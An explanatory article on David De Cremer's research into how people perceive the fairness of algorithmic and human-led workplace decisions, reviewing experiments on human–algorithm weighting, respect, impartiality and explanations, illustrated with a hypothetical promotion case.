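# David De Cremer on fairness in human–algorithm decisions and why humans should lead

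## What does De Cremer say a fair AI requires?

David De Cremer is a Belgian-born behavioural scientist and management scholar who studies how people judge workplace decisions that algorithms make or help to make. He held chairs at Cambridge's Judge Business School and the National University of Singapore, where he founded the Centre on AI Technology for Humankind, according to the D'Amore-McKim School of Business' profile *David De Cremer* (2025). He joined D'Amore-McKim, part of Northeastern University in Boston, in July 2023 and stepped down as dean on July 1, 2026, as The Huntington News announced in *COE, DMSB deans to leave positions July 1* (2026). His main co-author on the experiments behind his advice is Jack McGuire, a management researcher who earned his doctorate in Singapore.

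Employers use algorithms to decide which applicants to interview and which employees get bonuses, promotions and further training. Researchers have studied the fairness of these decisions in two quite different ways. Most of the technical work measures statistical fairness in a system's outputs. An engineer compares groups, such as men and women, and checks whether the system selects the same share of each or makes mistakes about each equally often. De Cremer comes from organisational justice, which studies when people at work feel fairly treated. The field usually starts from the idea that "fairness is in the eye of the beholder", as Narayanan, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) put it in *Fairness perceptions of artificial intelligence*, a review that De Cremer and McGuire co-wrote. On this view, what matters is perceived fairness, or how fair a decision seems to the people who make, receive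 or observe it.

Perceptions of fairness are worth studying because people act on them. Staff who believe that a decision was unfair grow disappointed and resist it, even if the model behind it was statistically sound. De Cremer argues that the technical approach of cleaning the training data and writing a mathematical definition of fairness into the model would satisfy everyone only if people were perfectly rational judges of good design. Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues make a similar point in *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory*, a study of how crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judge hiring algorithms. They conclude that mathematical fairness alone does not secure acceptance or trust.

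The complaint is a little hard on the engineers. They can equalise error rates between men and women without assuming that anyone will feel better for it. A system that passes over qualified women more often than qualified men harms those women even if they never find out. De Cremer also calls fairness a social construct. This could mean that judgements of fairness depend on how people interpret what happens to them, an empirical claim that is hard to dispute. It could also mean, more strongly, that nobody can be wrong about a decision as long as everyone concerned is content. His advice to companies needs only the weaker claim, and the technical checks it calls for would make little sense under the stronger one.

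### The four kinds of perceived fairness

Narayanan and colleagues sort the research on how people see AI decisions into four types of fairness, which come from older research on human bosses. Distributive fairness concerns the outcome, meaning who got what and whether they deserved it. Procedural fairness concerns the process, for instance whether it used accurate information and allowed corrections. Interpersonal fairness concerns whether people were treated with courtesy and respect. Informational fairness concerns how the decision was explained. Some researchers, including Juijn and colleagues, combine the last two as "interactional" fairness.

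A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ from the statistics. Sixty employees, 40 men and 20 women, are up for promotion to team leader. An algorithm scores them and promotes the top 15. Suppose the company also knows exactly which of the 60 were ready for the job, though no real company could.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 40 | 20 |
| Ready for the job | 10 | 5 |
| Promoted | 10 | 5 |
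| Promoted and ready | 8 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 25% |
| Share of ready candidates passed over | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unready candidates promoted | about 7% | about 7% |

Selection rates and both error rates are equal for men and women, so an auditor comparing the two groups would find no difference. Anna was the only woman who was ready but did not get the post.

She has a distributive complaint, since three people who were not ready got promotions and she did not. If she had not been ready either, she would lose that complaint but might keep all the others. She can object to the process because the score counted only projects logged in the company's system, and nobody had logged the seven months she spent standing in for an absent team leader. She also had no chance to correct the record beforehand and no way to appeal afterwards. She can object to her treatment because the news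 came on a Friday evening in an automatic message addressed to her staff number, and her manager said nothing to her about it. Finally, the only explanation was one line stating that her score fell below the threshold, with no factors listed and no indication of what would raise the score next year.

None of this appears in the table, so the company could fix the message, the manners and the explanation without changing any of the table's figures.

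### The three practices of 2020

De Cremer (2020) turned this outlook into advice for companies in *What Does Building a Fair AI Really Entail?*, a September *Harvard Business Review* article. He argued that fair AI is essential in itself and is also a way to deal with people's distrust of AI systems. He also argued that computer scientists cannot deliver it alone and need to work with social scientists. The article pairs each of three ideas about fairness with a practice, and Anna's case helps show what each practice would change.

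One of De Cremer's ideas is that fairness is a collaborative act. He would train managers as devil's advocates, who argue against a conclusion to test it. They evaluate the algorithm's decisions using common sense and their intuitions about right and wrong. In the invented company, Anna's manager would see the list before any message went out. The manager, who knows about the seven months, would ask why the score doesn't count them and have the analysts recalculate it, which would correct the process and possibly the outcome.

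It also depends heavily on the manager. Much of the bias that companies hoped to escape by buying an algorithm came from intuition. A manager who finds Anna's rejection odd may see nothing odd in the rejection of somebody less familiar, and a manager looking at one case can't see the pattern across all sixty.

De Cremer and a colleague, De Schutter, have since made this kind of questioning more exact by using fairness theory, a psychological account in which people judge a decision by imagining alternatives to it. They ask whether they would have been better off if things had gone differently, whether the decision-maker could have acted otherwise, and whether the decision-maker should have. De Cremer and De Schutter propose that programmers build such what-if scenarios into AI advisers, and that leaders think through the ones the algorithm does not model. In Anna's case, an analyst can answer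 the "would" question by adding the missing months and checking whether her score clears the threshold. The "could" question is also easy, because a note from her manager would have been enough. Whether the company *should* have counted the months depends on how much it values such experience, which data on past promotions cannot settle.

De Cremer's article treats fairness as a negotiation between utility and humanity. He wants leaders to state their company's values and moral norms to guide compromises between what is useful and what people value. Suppose the algorithm above, which chose fifteen people for promotion, twelve of whom were ready, draws on records of who accepts late shifts at short notice. A second version ignores those records and gets eleven out of fifteen right. A company that has declared that caring for a child or a parent should not harm anyone's career can choose the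 second version, knowing that it will make one more poor appointment. Without such a declaration, the data scientists would probably pick the more accurate version by default, and the leaders might never learn that there had been a choice. The practice is only as good as the values, and a firm whose only stated value is results would keep using the late-shift records.

The remaining idea is perceived responsibility, meaning whether people can see who answers for a decision. De Cremer would hold data scientists and organisational leaders jointly responsible for evaluating the model against both technical definitions of fairness and the company's broader values. In Anna's company, an analyst would have to show the table to the head of personnel before launch, and both would sign. When Anna objects, both owe her a reply. The analyst can tell her how the score is produced, and the head of personnel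 can tell her why the company wanted it to work that way. This helps most with the explanation Anna receives and how she is treated. Humans have to answer for the decision because, in De Cremer's view, an algorithm lacks moral agency, the capacity to act on moral intentions and bear responsibility for what one does.

Managers, leaders and data scientists carry out all three practices, and Anna has no part in any of them. That gap is odd in an approach that treats fairness as a matter of perception, especially since researchers on procedural justice consider a chance to be heard one of its main elements. With a short form for checking their own records before the scoring, candidates would have caught the missing months sooner than any devil's advocate.

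### When an unfair system seems fair

If people respond to what they perceive, a company can improve those perceptions without changing the system. In a variation on the invented case, the algorithm promotes 13 of the 40 men (32.5%) and 2 of the 20 women (10%). This time Anna's manager gives her the news in person, thanks her for her work, takes her through a two-page explanation and tells her how to appeal. By three of the four measures of perceived fairness, she has been treated better than before. But she sees only her own result, and the gap between men and women is visible only to someone who has all sixty. She may well be satisfied with a system that promotes men at more than three times the rate of women.

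A company need not be cynical to overrate the fairness of its own AI. In experiments on what they call the inventor's bias, Cratsley and Fast found that people cast as the inventor of an AI system rated it as fairer than other stakeholders did, even though the system performed poorly and was objectively unfair. The inventors had come to see the system as part of themselves. People who had no part in creating a system can make a related mistake. According to HKUST Business Review, the magazine of a Hong Kong business school, people take AI to be unemotional and rule-bound, so organisations may spend too little on auditing it after launch. The magazine recommends rigorous testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards to address the gap between perceived and actual fairness.

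The objection has some force against De Cremer in particular, because he defends perceived fairness partly on the grounds that it makes employees more willing to work and experiment with AI. An employer might want that willingness even for a system that does not deserve it. De Cremer was almost certainly aware of this danger, since his own centre in Singapore, AiTH, complained that "human-centred AI" is often "used more as a PR strategy" to sell courses and digital-transformation projects.

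In his 2020 article, De Cremer says data scientists and leaders must check the model against technical definitions of fairness as well as company values. An analyst who compares selection rates will see the gap between 32.5% and 10%, however gracious the manager was. De Cremer has also proposed remedies for data scientists to use against bias in recruitment algorithms, which suggests he doesn't think fairness is only a matter of perception. He treats perceived fairness as a further test that a system has to pass, so companies could not substitute good manners for equal treatment.

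De Cremer does not say what a company should do when the two tests of fairness conflict, and his own practices could cause such a conflict. In the original table, men and women are promoted at equal rates. If the devil's advocates reverse two promotions of women and give the posts to two men, each time for a reason that colleagues find sensible, 12 of 40 men and 3 of 20 women are promoted, or 30% against 15%. Staff may well think the process is fairer than before, because people who know the candidates have looked at them, but it is much less fair when measured by equal selection rates. De Cremer's three practices bring this conflict up for discussion without establishing which claim should take priority. A cautious company would go beyond his advice by requiring decisions to pass the statistical check, however well candidates are treated, and by repeating the check after managers have given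 their views.

### From the single decision to the company

De Cremer's book *The AI-Savvy Leader* (Harvard Business Review Press, June 2024) argues that leaders should take back the lead from AI, though it is mostly not about fairness. In The People Space's *Becoming an AI-savvy leader*, he says that too many leaders let AI lead business practice. According to Hasan's (2026) review, also titled *The AI-Savvy Leader*, the book's central claim is that successful AI adoption depends on engaged, human-centred leadership. The book urges managers to augment workers rather than replace them, and to give AI mainly simple tasks so that employees have more time for creative ones, according to Publishers Weekly's *The AI-Savvy Leader*.

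According to *The AI-Savvy Leader · Book Review*, by the consultancy Innovation Vista, the questions De Cremer wants leaders to ask include who benefits from a project and how the company will ensure fairness and inclusion. This is close to the 2020 advice that leaders should state the company's values, and there is no sign in these accounts of the book that he has withdrawn the call for technical checks.

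However, "lead" means something different in De Cremer's book than in his experiments with McGuire. In the book, humans lead when executives decide what the company wants AI for. Executives could do that thoroughly and still let an algorithm turn Anna down without anyone reviewing the decision. Conversely, a supervisor could have the final say on every promotion in a firm that had left its whole AI strategy to the technical team. The experiments use a narrower sense, leadership within a single decision. De Cremer and McGuire report that people prefer human-led decisions, meaning joint decisions in which the person has more say than the algorithm.

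## Do people want the human to lead?

The claim that people prefer human-led decisions rests mainly on two papers that De Cremer co-wrote, one about managers and one about present and future employees. Both came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so they reflect what people thought of algorithms when few had ever talked to one.

Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, report five studies with 1,025 managers in total. They measured how much say the human and the machine had by the percentage each contributed to a decision. Managers' acceptance rose as the human's share increased to about 70%, then levelled off. On average, managers accepted a decision that was 70% human about as readily as one that was entirely human. A company can therefore give the machine up to about 30% of the say before acceptance starts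 to fall.

The managers' preferences varied widely around the average. About 5% wanted the machine to have more say than the human, 15% wanted an equal partnership, 50% wanted the human to have more say and 30% wanted humans to keep complete control. So 80% wanted the human to lead, but 70% wanted the machine to have some say. A company that adopts a 70–30 rule in the human's favour will suit the largest group but not the 30% who wanted complete human control.

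In *Human-algorithm collaboration works best if humans lead (because it is fair!)*, De Cremer and McGuire (2022) report two experiments, with 237 and 684 participants, in which people judged working with an algorithm to be unfair when the algorithm led the decision-making. Participants were willing to bear "high financial costs" to avoid this. But they did not want to exclude the algorithm, and seemed to prefer a partnership of about 60% human to 40% algorithm. De Cremer and McGuire conclude that people hold an "implicit theory", an assumption they may never have put into words, that humans should lead and algorithms should follow.

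The financial costs are the most striking part of this, because giving up money to avoid an arrangement is better evidence than ticking "unfair" on a form, provided that the money is real and not, for example, a fictional company's profit. The paper's abstract does not state whether the money was real, how large the costs were, what task the participants had or how the researchers measured fairness. *For What It's Worth*, an independent study by Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022), similarly found that people act against their economic self-interest to avoid bargaining with AI systems. But an AI in a negotiation is an opponent, and people may have reasons to avoid it that don't apply to a colleague.

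The preference for human leadership also doesn't require the implicit theory meant to explain it. People who think humans are more accurate, or who worry about their jobs, would want the human to lead even without a general theory about who leads and who follows.

### Why 60–40 in one paper and 70–30 in the other?

The two figures measure different things. De Cremer and McGuire report the division that people seemed to prefer, while Haesevoets and colleagues report the point at which a larger human share stopped helping. The respondents also differed. Managers were rating how much of their own job to give to a machine, so they would probably accept a slightly smaller machine share than employees would.

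The mix of opinions in a sample can also shift the average by several points. Suppose the four groups of managers want human shares of 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%, and the average is 74%. If half of those who want 100% switch to 50%, the average falls to about 67%, although 70% remains the most common preference. A ten-point gap between two samples could easily arise this way. Both papers support giving humans the larger share and the algorithm a substantial one, but neither figure is precise enough to write into a hiring policy.

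### What a share decides

A share is less definite than it sounds. Suppose a manager scores a job candidate 80, an algorithm scores her 50, and the company hires anyone whose combined score reaches 65. To get the combined score, the company multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

| Human–algorithm weighting | Calculation | Combined score | Result at a pass mark of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
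| 70–30 | 56 + 15 | 71 | Hired |
| 60–40 | 48 + 20 | 68 | Hired |
| 50–50 | 40 + 25 | 65 | Hired, just |
| 40–60 | 32 + 30 | 62 | Rejected |

With a pass mark of 70, the candidate would get the job under a 70–30 weighting but not under 60–40, so even the small difference between the two papers could matter to her. If the manager and the algorithm had both given her 80, she would have passed whatever the weights.

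Giving the manager more weight does not always let the manager decide the outcome. If the manager scores two candidates 78 and 74, and the algorithm scores them 40 and 90, a 60–40 weighting in the manager's favour gives them 62.8 and 80.4. The manager's second choice wins by almost 18 points because the manager's scores differ by only 4 points and the algorithm's differ by 50. A company could truthfully describe this process as 60% human even if the algorithm's scores determined most of the rankings.

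A manager's weight in the combined score also differs from her authority over the decision. Suppose she has only 10% of the weight and scores a candidate 40, while the algorithm scores him 90. His combined score is 85, well above the pass mark, but if she has a veto, she can still reject him. Nobody is hired without her consent, so in that sense she leads whatever the weights. Conversely, with 90% of the weight, her score of 80 for a candidate the algorithm scored 50 would produce a combined 77. But if the algorithm first removes everyone it scores below 55, the manager never sees that candidate.

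Haesevoets and colleagues asked about the human's weight in a decision, and the 60–40 figure also describes shares. Companies that promise that "a human makes the final decision" are describing who has authority. To find out whether that promise would satisfy people, experiments would need to vary how much the human contributes separately from who has the final say.

### Contribution and the last word

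Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, come close to such a test. They recruited 1,598 American crowdworkers on MTurk, an online marketplace, and randomly assigned each to one of four procedures. Each participant read three short scenarios, about predicting where violent crime will occur, admitting pupils to a school and assigning refugees to places where they are likely to find work. The procedure was the same in all three, and participants did not learn the outcome of any case. They rated the fairness of the procedure, and the accuracy of the prediction behind it, from 1 to 7.

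| Who analyses the case | Who has the final say | Average fairness | Average perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | Human | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An algorithm, and always a human too | Human | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An algorithm, and only sometimes a human | Human | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm | Algorithm | 4.64 | 4.83 |

A human has the final say in both mixed procedures, but the one in which the human always analyses the case scores 0.36 points higher. Removing both the final say and the occasional human analysis lowers the score by only another 0.20. People appear to care at least as much about whether someone has looked at the case as about who formally decides it, so an official who merely signs off on the computer's output gains little credit for having the final say.

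The results also support De Cremer and McGuire in that participants did not want to keep the algorithm out. They rated a human working with an algorithm as fairer than a human alone. But their ratings of a human working alone and a human who usually relied on the algorithm did not differ significantly, which does not fit well with the idea that fairness rises steadily with the human's share. The differences are also small. Even full automation scored above the midpoint of the scale, only 0.56 points below the best-rated procedure.

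Involving a human who has no authority does not seem to be enough either. Researchers at the Rotterdam School of Management found that customers reacted less positively to favourable decisions when an algorithm had made them. Human involvement did not offset this as long as the algorithm still decided. Together with the Max Planck experiment, this suggests that people want somebody who examines the case and can also change the result.

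The closest test in a workplace setting is a master's thesis, so it deserves less weight. In *The Human Touch in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision-Making*, Gescher (2023) predicted that employees would show the pattern Haesevoets and colleagues had found among managers, rating a decision fairest when the human had the last word, less fair in an equal partnership and least fair when the AI had the last word. She gave 797 participants, most of them German, scenarios about promotions, bonuses and career training. They rated the equal partnership fairest, in which the human and the AI separately assess the parts of the case that each is better at and the company combines their results. Not every mixed arrangement was rated fairer than full automation.

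In the invented company from the previous section, a manager who approves the algorithm's list on a Friday afternoon has the final say on Anna's promotion. Going by these experiments, Anna would probably not think highly of that process. She might think better of it if the manager first wrote an independent assessment of her seven months as a stand-in.

### How strong is the preference, and for which human?

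Even where people prefer human decision-makers, that preference has limits. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, each with a record of past errors. The decisions were either which defendants to release before trial or which applicants should get a bank loan. When performance was equal, respondents preferred humans on average.

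Performance also strongly affected people's choices. Each extra percentage point of loan defaults lowered a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by 4.3 points, and each extra point of crime by released defendants lowered it by 1.1. People who would otherwise choose a human could therefore choose an algorithm with a much better record, though respondents differed a lot in which kind of decision-maker they preferred. Bansak and Paulson did not offer a joint decision as an option, so their result bears on whether people prefer humans to algorithms, not on who should lead when the two work together.

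Respondents also cared surprisingly little about statistical fairness, which the survey defined as equal rates of wrongful detention or loan refusal for white and minority people. In the pretrial scenario, they valued closing a 20-point gap between the groups about as much as cutting both groups' error rates by three points. People who prefer a human judge may therefore not have considered whether a human or an algorithm would treat the groups more equally.

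Whether people want a human to lead also depends on whether they are that human. In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants who had to delegate a prediction chose an algorithm over another person 66% of the time, although they knew the two were equally accurate. When they could adjust the recommendation themselves, the share choosing the algorithm rose by 7 percentage points.

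This makes the managers' answers harder to apply to their staff. When a manager says that humans should have 70% of the weight, those humans are people in the manager's own position. For Anna, a human-led decision gives her boss more say over her career, and whether she wants that must depend partly on the boss.

### From scores to agents

The older experiments were also based on a division of labour that is becoming less typical. A 60–40 split makes sense when a person and a program each produce a judgement and somebody combines them. But AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip or drafting and sending a report. An agent may do nearly all the work and then wait for a person to approve it, so it is hard to say what the human's percentage would be.

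In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. They placed the answers on a five-level scale, from an agent that works entirely alone to one that needs continuous human involvement. The middle level, which they call an equal partnership, was the most commonly desired one in 45.2% of the occupations. The question asked how much collaboration with the AI would be needed to complete the task effectively, and the middle answer was "moderate", so a worker could choose it and still expect to make every decision. The result therefore doesn't show that workers have moved from wanting a human majority to accepting an even split. Workers also tended to want more human involvement than the AI experts in the study thought necessary.

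Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, distinguished between carrying out a task, collaborating on it, leading it and having authority over it. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, each of whom judged nine of 45 scenarios. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than mental health, physical health or professional ones. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human stays involved or keeps the final authority.

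That conclusion seems a little generous given their own figures. Respondents who were open to at least some automation asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48% of their usable written answers, and explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override the result in only 8.8%. Perhaps they took that right for granted, or many of them may not think about authority until something goes wrong.

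Other recent experiments observed what people do with an AI, with mixed results. In *Human–AI collaboration*, participants who worked with AI teammates preferred agents that deferred to them and left them something meaningful to contribute. This fits the idea that humans should lead, though the human leading was again the participant. Economists led by Fabian Dvorak at the University of Konstanz ran games for real money with over three thousand participants, in which a conversational AI could make choices that affected other people's earnings. Knowing that an AI was involved reduced people's trust, according to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026).

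*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) is awkward for De Cremer. Participants gathered materials and made iron pickaxes in a virtual world while a manager's avatar watched them. Either an AI or a human manager evaluated each round of work and set their pay based on it. As the title indicates, workers under the AI tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. If people resist decisions led by an algorithm, one would expect them to resist a pay cut from an AI manager. The workers may still have thought the pay unfair, and an employer could benefit from their willingness to keep working anyway.

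## Why do algorithmic decisions seem less fair, and when do they not?

De Cremer and his co-authors have proposed two main reasons why people rate algorithms as less fair: an algorithm is not a person, and being judged by one feels disrespectful. Any explanation must also account for experiments in which people considered the algorithm fairer or chose it over a human.

### The "mere human" effect

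McGuire and De Cremer (2022), in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, compared reactions to a leader's decision with moral consequences for an organisation. The leader was an algorithm for some participants, a human for others, and a human they knew to be humble for the rest. Participants found the decision less fair, less trustworthy and less legitimate when the leader was an algorithm. Those who rated the decision lower on these measures also tended to accept it less and think worse of the organisation.

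Reactions to the two human leaders did not differ significantly on any measure. McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer human leaders primarily because they are human, not necessarily because of their moral values. They call this the "mere human" effect.

The claim about values rests on finding no difference, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest one. McGuire and De Cremer planned for about 176 participants, which would give them a 90% chance of detecting a fairly large difference among the three groups (a Cohen's f of 0.3, where convention calls 0.25 medium and 0.4 large). They ended up with slightly fewer because some people failed the attention checks. Splitting 176 people evenly would put about 59 in each group. If humility raised ratings by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual answers), a comparison of two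 groups that size would detect the effect only a little more than a third of the time.

Humility is also only one virtue, and people may assume any leader is decent until they hear otherwise. A harder test would include a human leader with a reputation for prejudice. If being human is what makes a leader seem fair, that leader should still seem fairer than the algorithm.

How human an algorithm seems may also be a matter of degree. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people followed an AI supervisor's moral advice less than a human's, but followed it more when the AI seemed more human. Their explanation is that people worried less about how an AI supervisor would judge them, which has little to do with fairness.

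### Respect and individual attention

A more specific explanation is that people feel an algorithm hasn't really looked at them. *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies in which Americans recruited online rated how respectful and how free of bias an evaluation was, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, d is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

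| Study | Situation | People | Respect, AI vs human | d | Freedom from bias, AI vs human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own recent job interview, with an AI or with a human on Zoom | 197 | 3.91 vs 4.61 | 0.85 | 3.88 vs 4.39 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Own job interview with both, recalling one of the two | 195 | 3.80 vs 4.30 | 0.61 | 3.68 vs 3.96 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Imagined performance report at a bank | 403 | 2.59 vs 3.53 | 0.82 | 3.23 vs 3.48 | 0.29 |
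| 4 | Imagined performance review at an insurer | 198 | 3.04 vs 3.49 | 0.37 | 3.27 vs 3.51 | 0.21 (not significant) |

Study 1 used real interviews but did not assign people to them at random, so the groups may also have differed in their jobs and employers. They also seem to have differed in job offers. Chun and colleagues write that the AI group received more offers, but their own correlations show that it received fewer. People who got an offer gave higher ratings, so disappointment probably explains some of the raw gap. Holding offers, salary, interview length and other features constant shrank the respect gap by about a fifth.

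Chun and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences could remain, and designed Study 2 to address them. Its participants had all faced both an AI and a human evaluator for the same job, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to describe one of them before giving ratings. In Study 3, half the participants imagined that the report was about them, and half that it was about an employee called Jason. The gap between AI and human evaluators was about the same in both cases, so wounded pride alone doesn't explain it.

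In Study 3 the report came from the manager who supervised the employee's work, while in Study 4 the review came from a senior vice-president in charge of performance management. The respect gap fell from 0.94 points to 0.45. The company and the sample also changed, but the drop suggests that much of what people miss is a boss who knows their work, and that a remote executive may be a poor substitute.

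When Chun and colleagues pooled the four studies, the effect on respect was about twice as large as the effect on perceived bias (0.75 versus 0.35). Their method assumes that all four estimate the same underlying effect, which is doubtful when the respect gaps range from 0.37 to 0.85.

They also checked whether either complaint, disrespect or bias, could explain the other. In all four studies, among people who thought their evaluations equally free of bias, those with an AI evaluator felt less respected. Among people who felt equally respected, those with an AI evaluator did not see more bias, and in Study 3 they saw less. This fits the idea that disrespect is the main complaint and that suspicion of bias mostly comes along with it. If so, employees could feel disrespected by an algorithm even after their company proved it was unbiased.

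The check can't establish which feeling causes which, because the researchers never varied the feelings themselves and participants reported both in the same sitting. Imprecise measurement could also produce part of the pattern. In Study 3, answers to the three questions about bias were much less consistent with one another than answers to the three about respect (a reliability of 0.68 against 0.96, where 1 is perfect). When perceived bias is poorly measured, controlling for it removes only some of its influence, and what remains can look like a separate effect on respect. Chun and colleagues caution that perceived bias still matters.

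Study 4 also measured individualised consideration, the sense that one's particular characteristics were taken into account. It averaged 2.74 for the AI and 3.23 for the vice-president, and in the statistical model it accounted for 0.32 of the 0.45-point gap in respect. But it was as closely correlated with freedom from bias (0.73) as with respect (0.72), so participants may partly have been giving the same general opinion of the evaluation on all three measures. A better test would vary how much individual attention the employee receives, for example by comparing an AI that asks Anna what she did during her seven months as a stand-in with a manager who runs her file through a formula.

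*Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, a survey from outside De Cremer's group, is consistent with this. Algorithmic evaluation was related to job satisfaction mainly through a feeling of being dehumanised, and much less through workload. These associations don't show that the evaluations caused the feeling.

### When people want an impartial judge

People can believe that a machine is more impartial and still want a human to decide. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where an experienced HR manager decides and one where an AI does. On a slider from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.18. Yet 76.7% chose the HR manager. Participants also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job, and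 one complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". People therefore prefer human judges partly because they can influence them, which has little to do with fairness.

Their second experiment comes close to the harder test of the "mere human" effect. In it, 369 people chose between a human who favoured certain demographic groups and an AI that ignored demographics, for decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. When the human's bias worked in their favour, 63% chose the human, but only 19% did when it worked against them, so being human was not enough to make the human the preferred choice. When participants did not know which way the bias would go, 63% chose the AI. This is the best evidence that they valued impartiality itself, since self-interest gave them no obvious reason to pick either.

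A subtler hint of bias had a weaker effect. In a third experiment, 318 people imagined being a retail manager whom others in the trade either respected or looked down on, and chose whether a human or an AI would interview them for a new job. Among those who imagined being respected, 19.3% chose the AI, compared with 41.4% of those who imagined being looked down on. Most people in both groups still chose the human.

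### Choosing beforehand and judging afterwards

Claudy and colleagues' participants had nothing real at stake, but those in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) played for money. The 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. A decision-maker with no stake in the result could then redistribute the tokens within each pair of participants. Before seeing any decisions, participants chose between a human told to be fair and an algorithm based on 506 other people's answers about what was fair. They chose the algorithm more than 60% of the time.

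Fear of bias doesn't seem to explain why participants preferred the algorithm. For some participants, the human would know which of two paintings each person preferred, a trivial detail that can still lead people to favour their own group. Participants chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time with this information and 63.3% of the time without it. They did notice the information, because those who had it later rated the decisions lower.

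Participants chose the algorithm, but once they had seen the results, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for what each decision had given them. This difference in fairness is uncertain, because in the pooled analysis it was only about half as large and not statistically significant.

Consistency mattered much more. People rated a redistribution almost 1.4 points less fair when it followed no recognisable principle, such as equal shares or reward for effort, whether a human or the algorithm had made it. The algorithm produced these in 13% of cases and humans in 3%, because the algorithm drew a separate answer from the survey for each task. It could therefore share out what one person had earned by effort but leave another's lucky winnings alone, a fault that better design could remove.

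People who have received bad news may even find an algorithm fairer than a human. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 participants. In the first, business students imagined a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and a job offer. Those who lost rated an AI 0.72 points fairer than an HR manager on a seven-point scale, while those who won rated the two about equally. American adults who imagined losing a bonus rated the AI 0.53 points fairer. In a later experiment, students doing a clicking task all learned that they had to do five extra practice rounds. They thought this decision was fairer when it came from an AI than from a research assistant, apparently because the AI seemed unemotional.

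Two details help reconcile this with Chun and colleagues' findings. Choi and Chao asked how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was, but not how respectful. Their early scenarios also said that the AI would consider each person's past behaviour at work, the kind of attention that Chun and colleagues' participants found lacking. The last experiment left that sentence out, and the AI's lead shrank to about 0.3 points, though the participants were different too.

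In that experiment, some people also read a reminder that algorithms can copy managers' biases. Choi and Chao report that the reminder removed the AI's advantage over the human. Their coefficients imply a weaker effect, with the AI rated about halfway between the human manager and the AI without the reminder, and not clearly different from either.

Earlier research found that job applicants preferred a human decision-maker when they were accepted but had no preference when they were rejected. Choi and Chao suggest that applicants hope to gain something, whereas their own participants already belonged to the company and stood to lose something. They did not vary whether participants stood to gain or lose, so this remains a hypothesis.

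### Grades and explanations

Chinese students rated AI as fairer than teachers even when no bad news was involved. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, Chai, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked 172 undergraduates to rate the fairness of teachers and AI as evaluators in three imagined situations, on a seven-point scale. AI scored 5.60 to teachers' 5.30 for a speaking test, and 5.48 to 5.20 for a final paper. The gap was widest for performance in class, at 5.40 to 4.78, where a teacher's likes and dislikes presumably can most affect the grade.

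In a second study, with 149 students, Chai and colleagues traced the AI's lead to perceived transparency. Their questionnaire defined transparency broadly, to include whether the evaluator used useful and sufficient information. For the final paper, the results imply that students would have rated the teacher about half a point fairer than the AI if both had seemed equally transparent. The researchers print this figure with a minus sign, but their confidence interval shows that it should be positive. People may still prefer a human evaluator who is transparent, a pattern De Cremer would recognise.

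In the third study, 145 students read about grades that came either with or without a note explaining them. They rated the AI 0.53 to 0.77 points higher than teachers when there was no note, but only 0.03 to 0.33 points higher when there was one. The note raised ratings of teachers by about two points and ratings of the AI by about one and a half, so an explanation affected ratings far more than whether a teacher or the AI did the grading.

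### What separates these cases from De Cremer's?

The type of task only partly explains whether people see algorithmic decisions as less fair. The preprint *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders* found that employees saw an algorithmic leader as fairer than a human one and were more willing to speak up to it on cognitive tasks, though not on emotional ones. This fits the common view that machines suit analytical work. But most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose the algorithm to divide up other people's earnings, which is a moral decision. In the study by Chai and colleagues, the AI did best on class performance, the least mechanical thing they asked about.

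Higher stakes don't reliably make people prefer human decision-makers either. Chugunova and Luhan's participants earned under nine euros on average, far less than a job is worth. But *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, a study of who should get COVID-19 vaccinations, found no preference between humans and algorithms.

What people know or assume about the human seems to matter more. McGuire and De Cremer compared the algorithm with an ordinary leader and a humble one, and the human interviewers in Chun and colleagues' first study scored 4.61 out of 5 for respect. An algorithm compares poorly with humans like these. Claudy and colleagues' participants, by contrast, learned outright that the human was biased.

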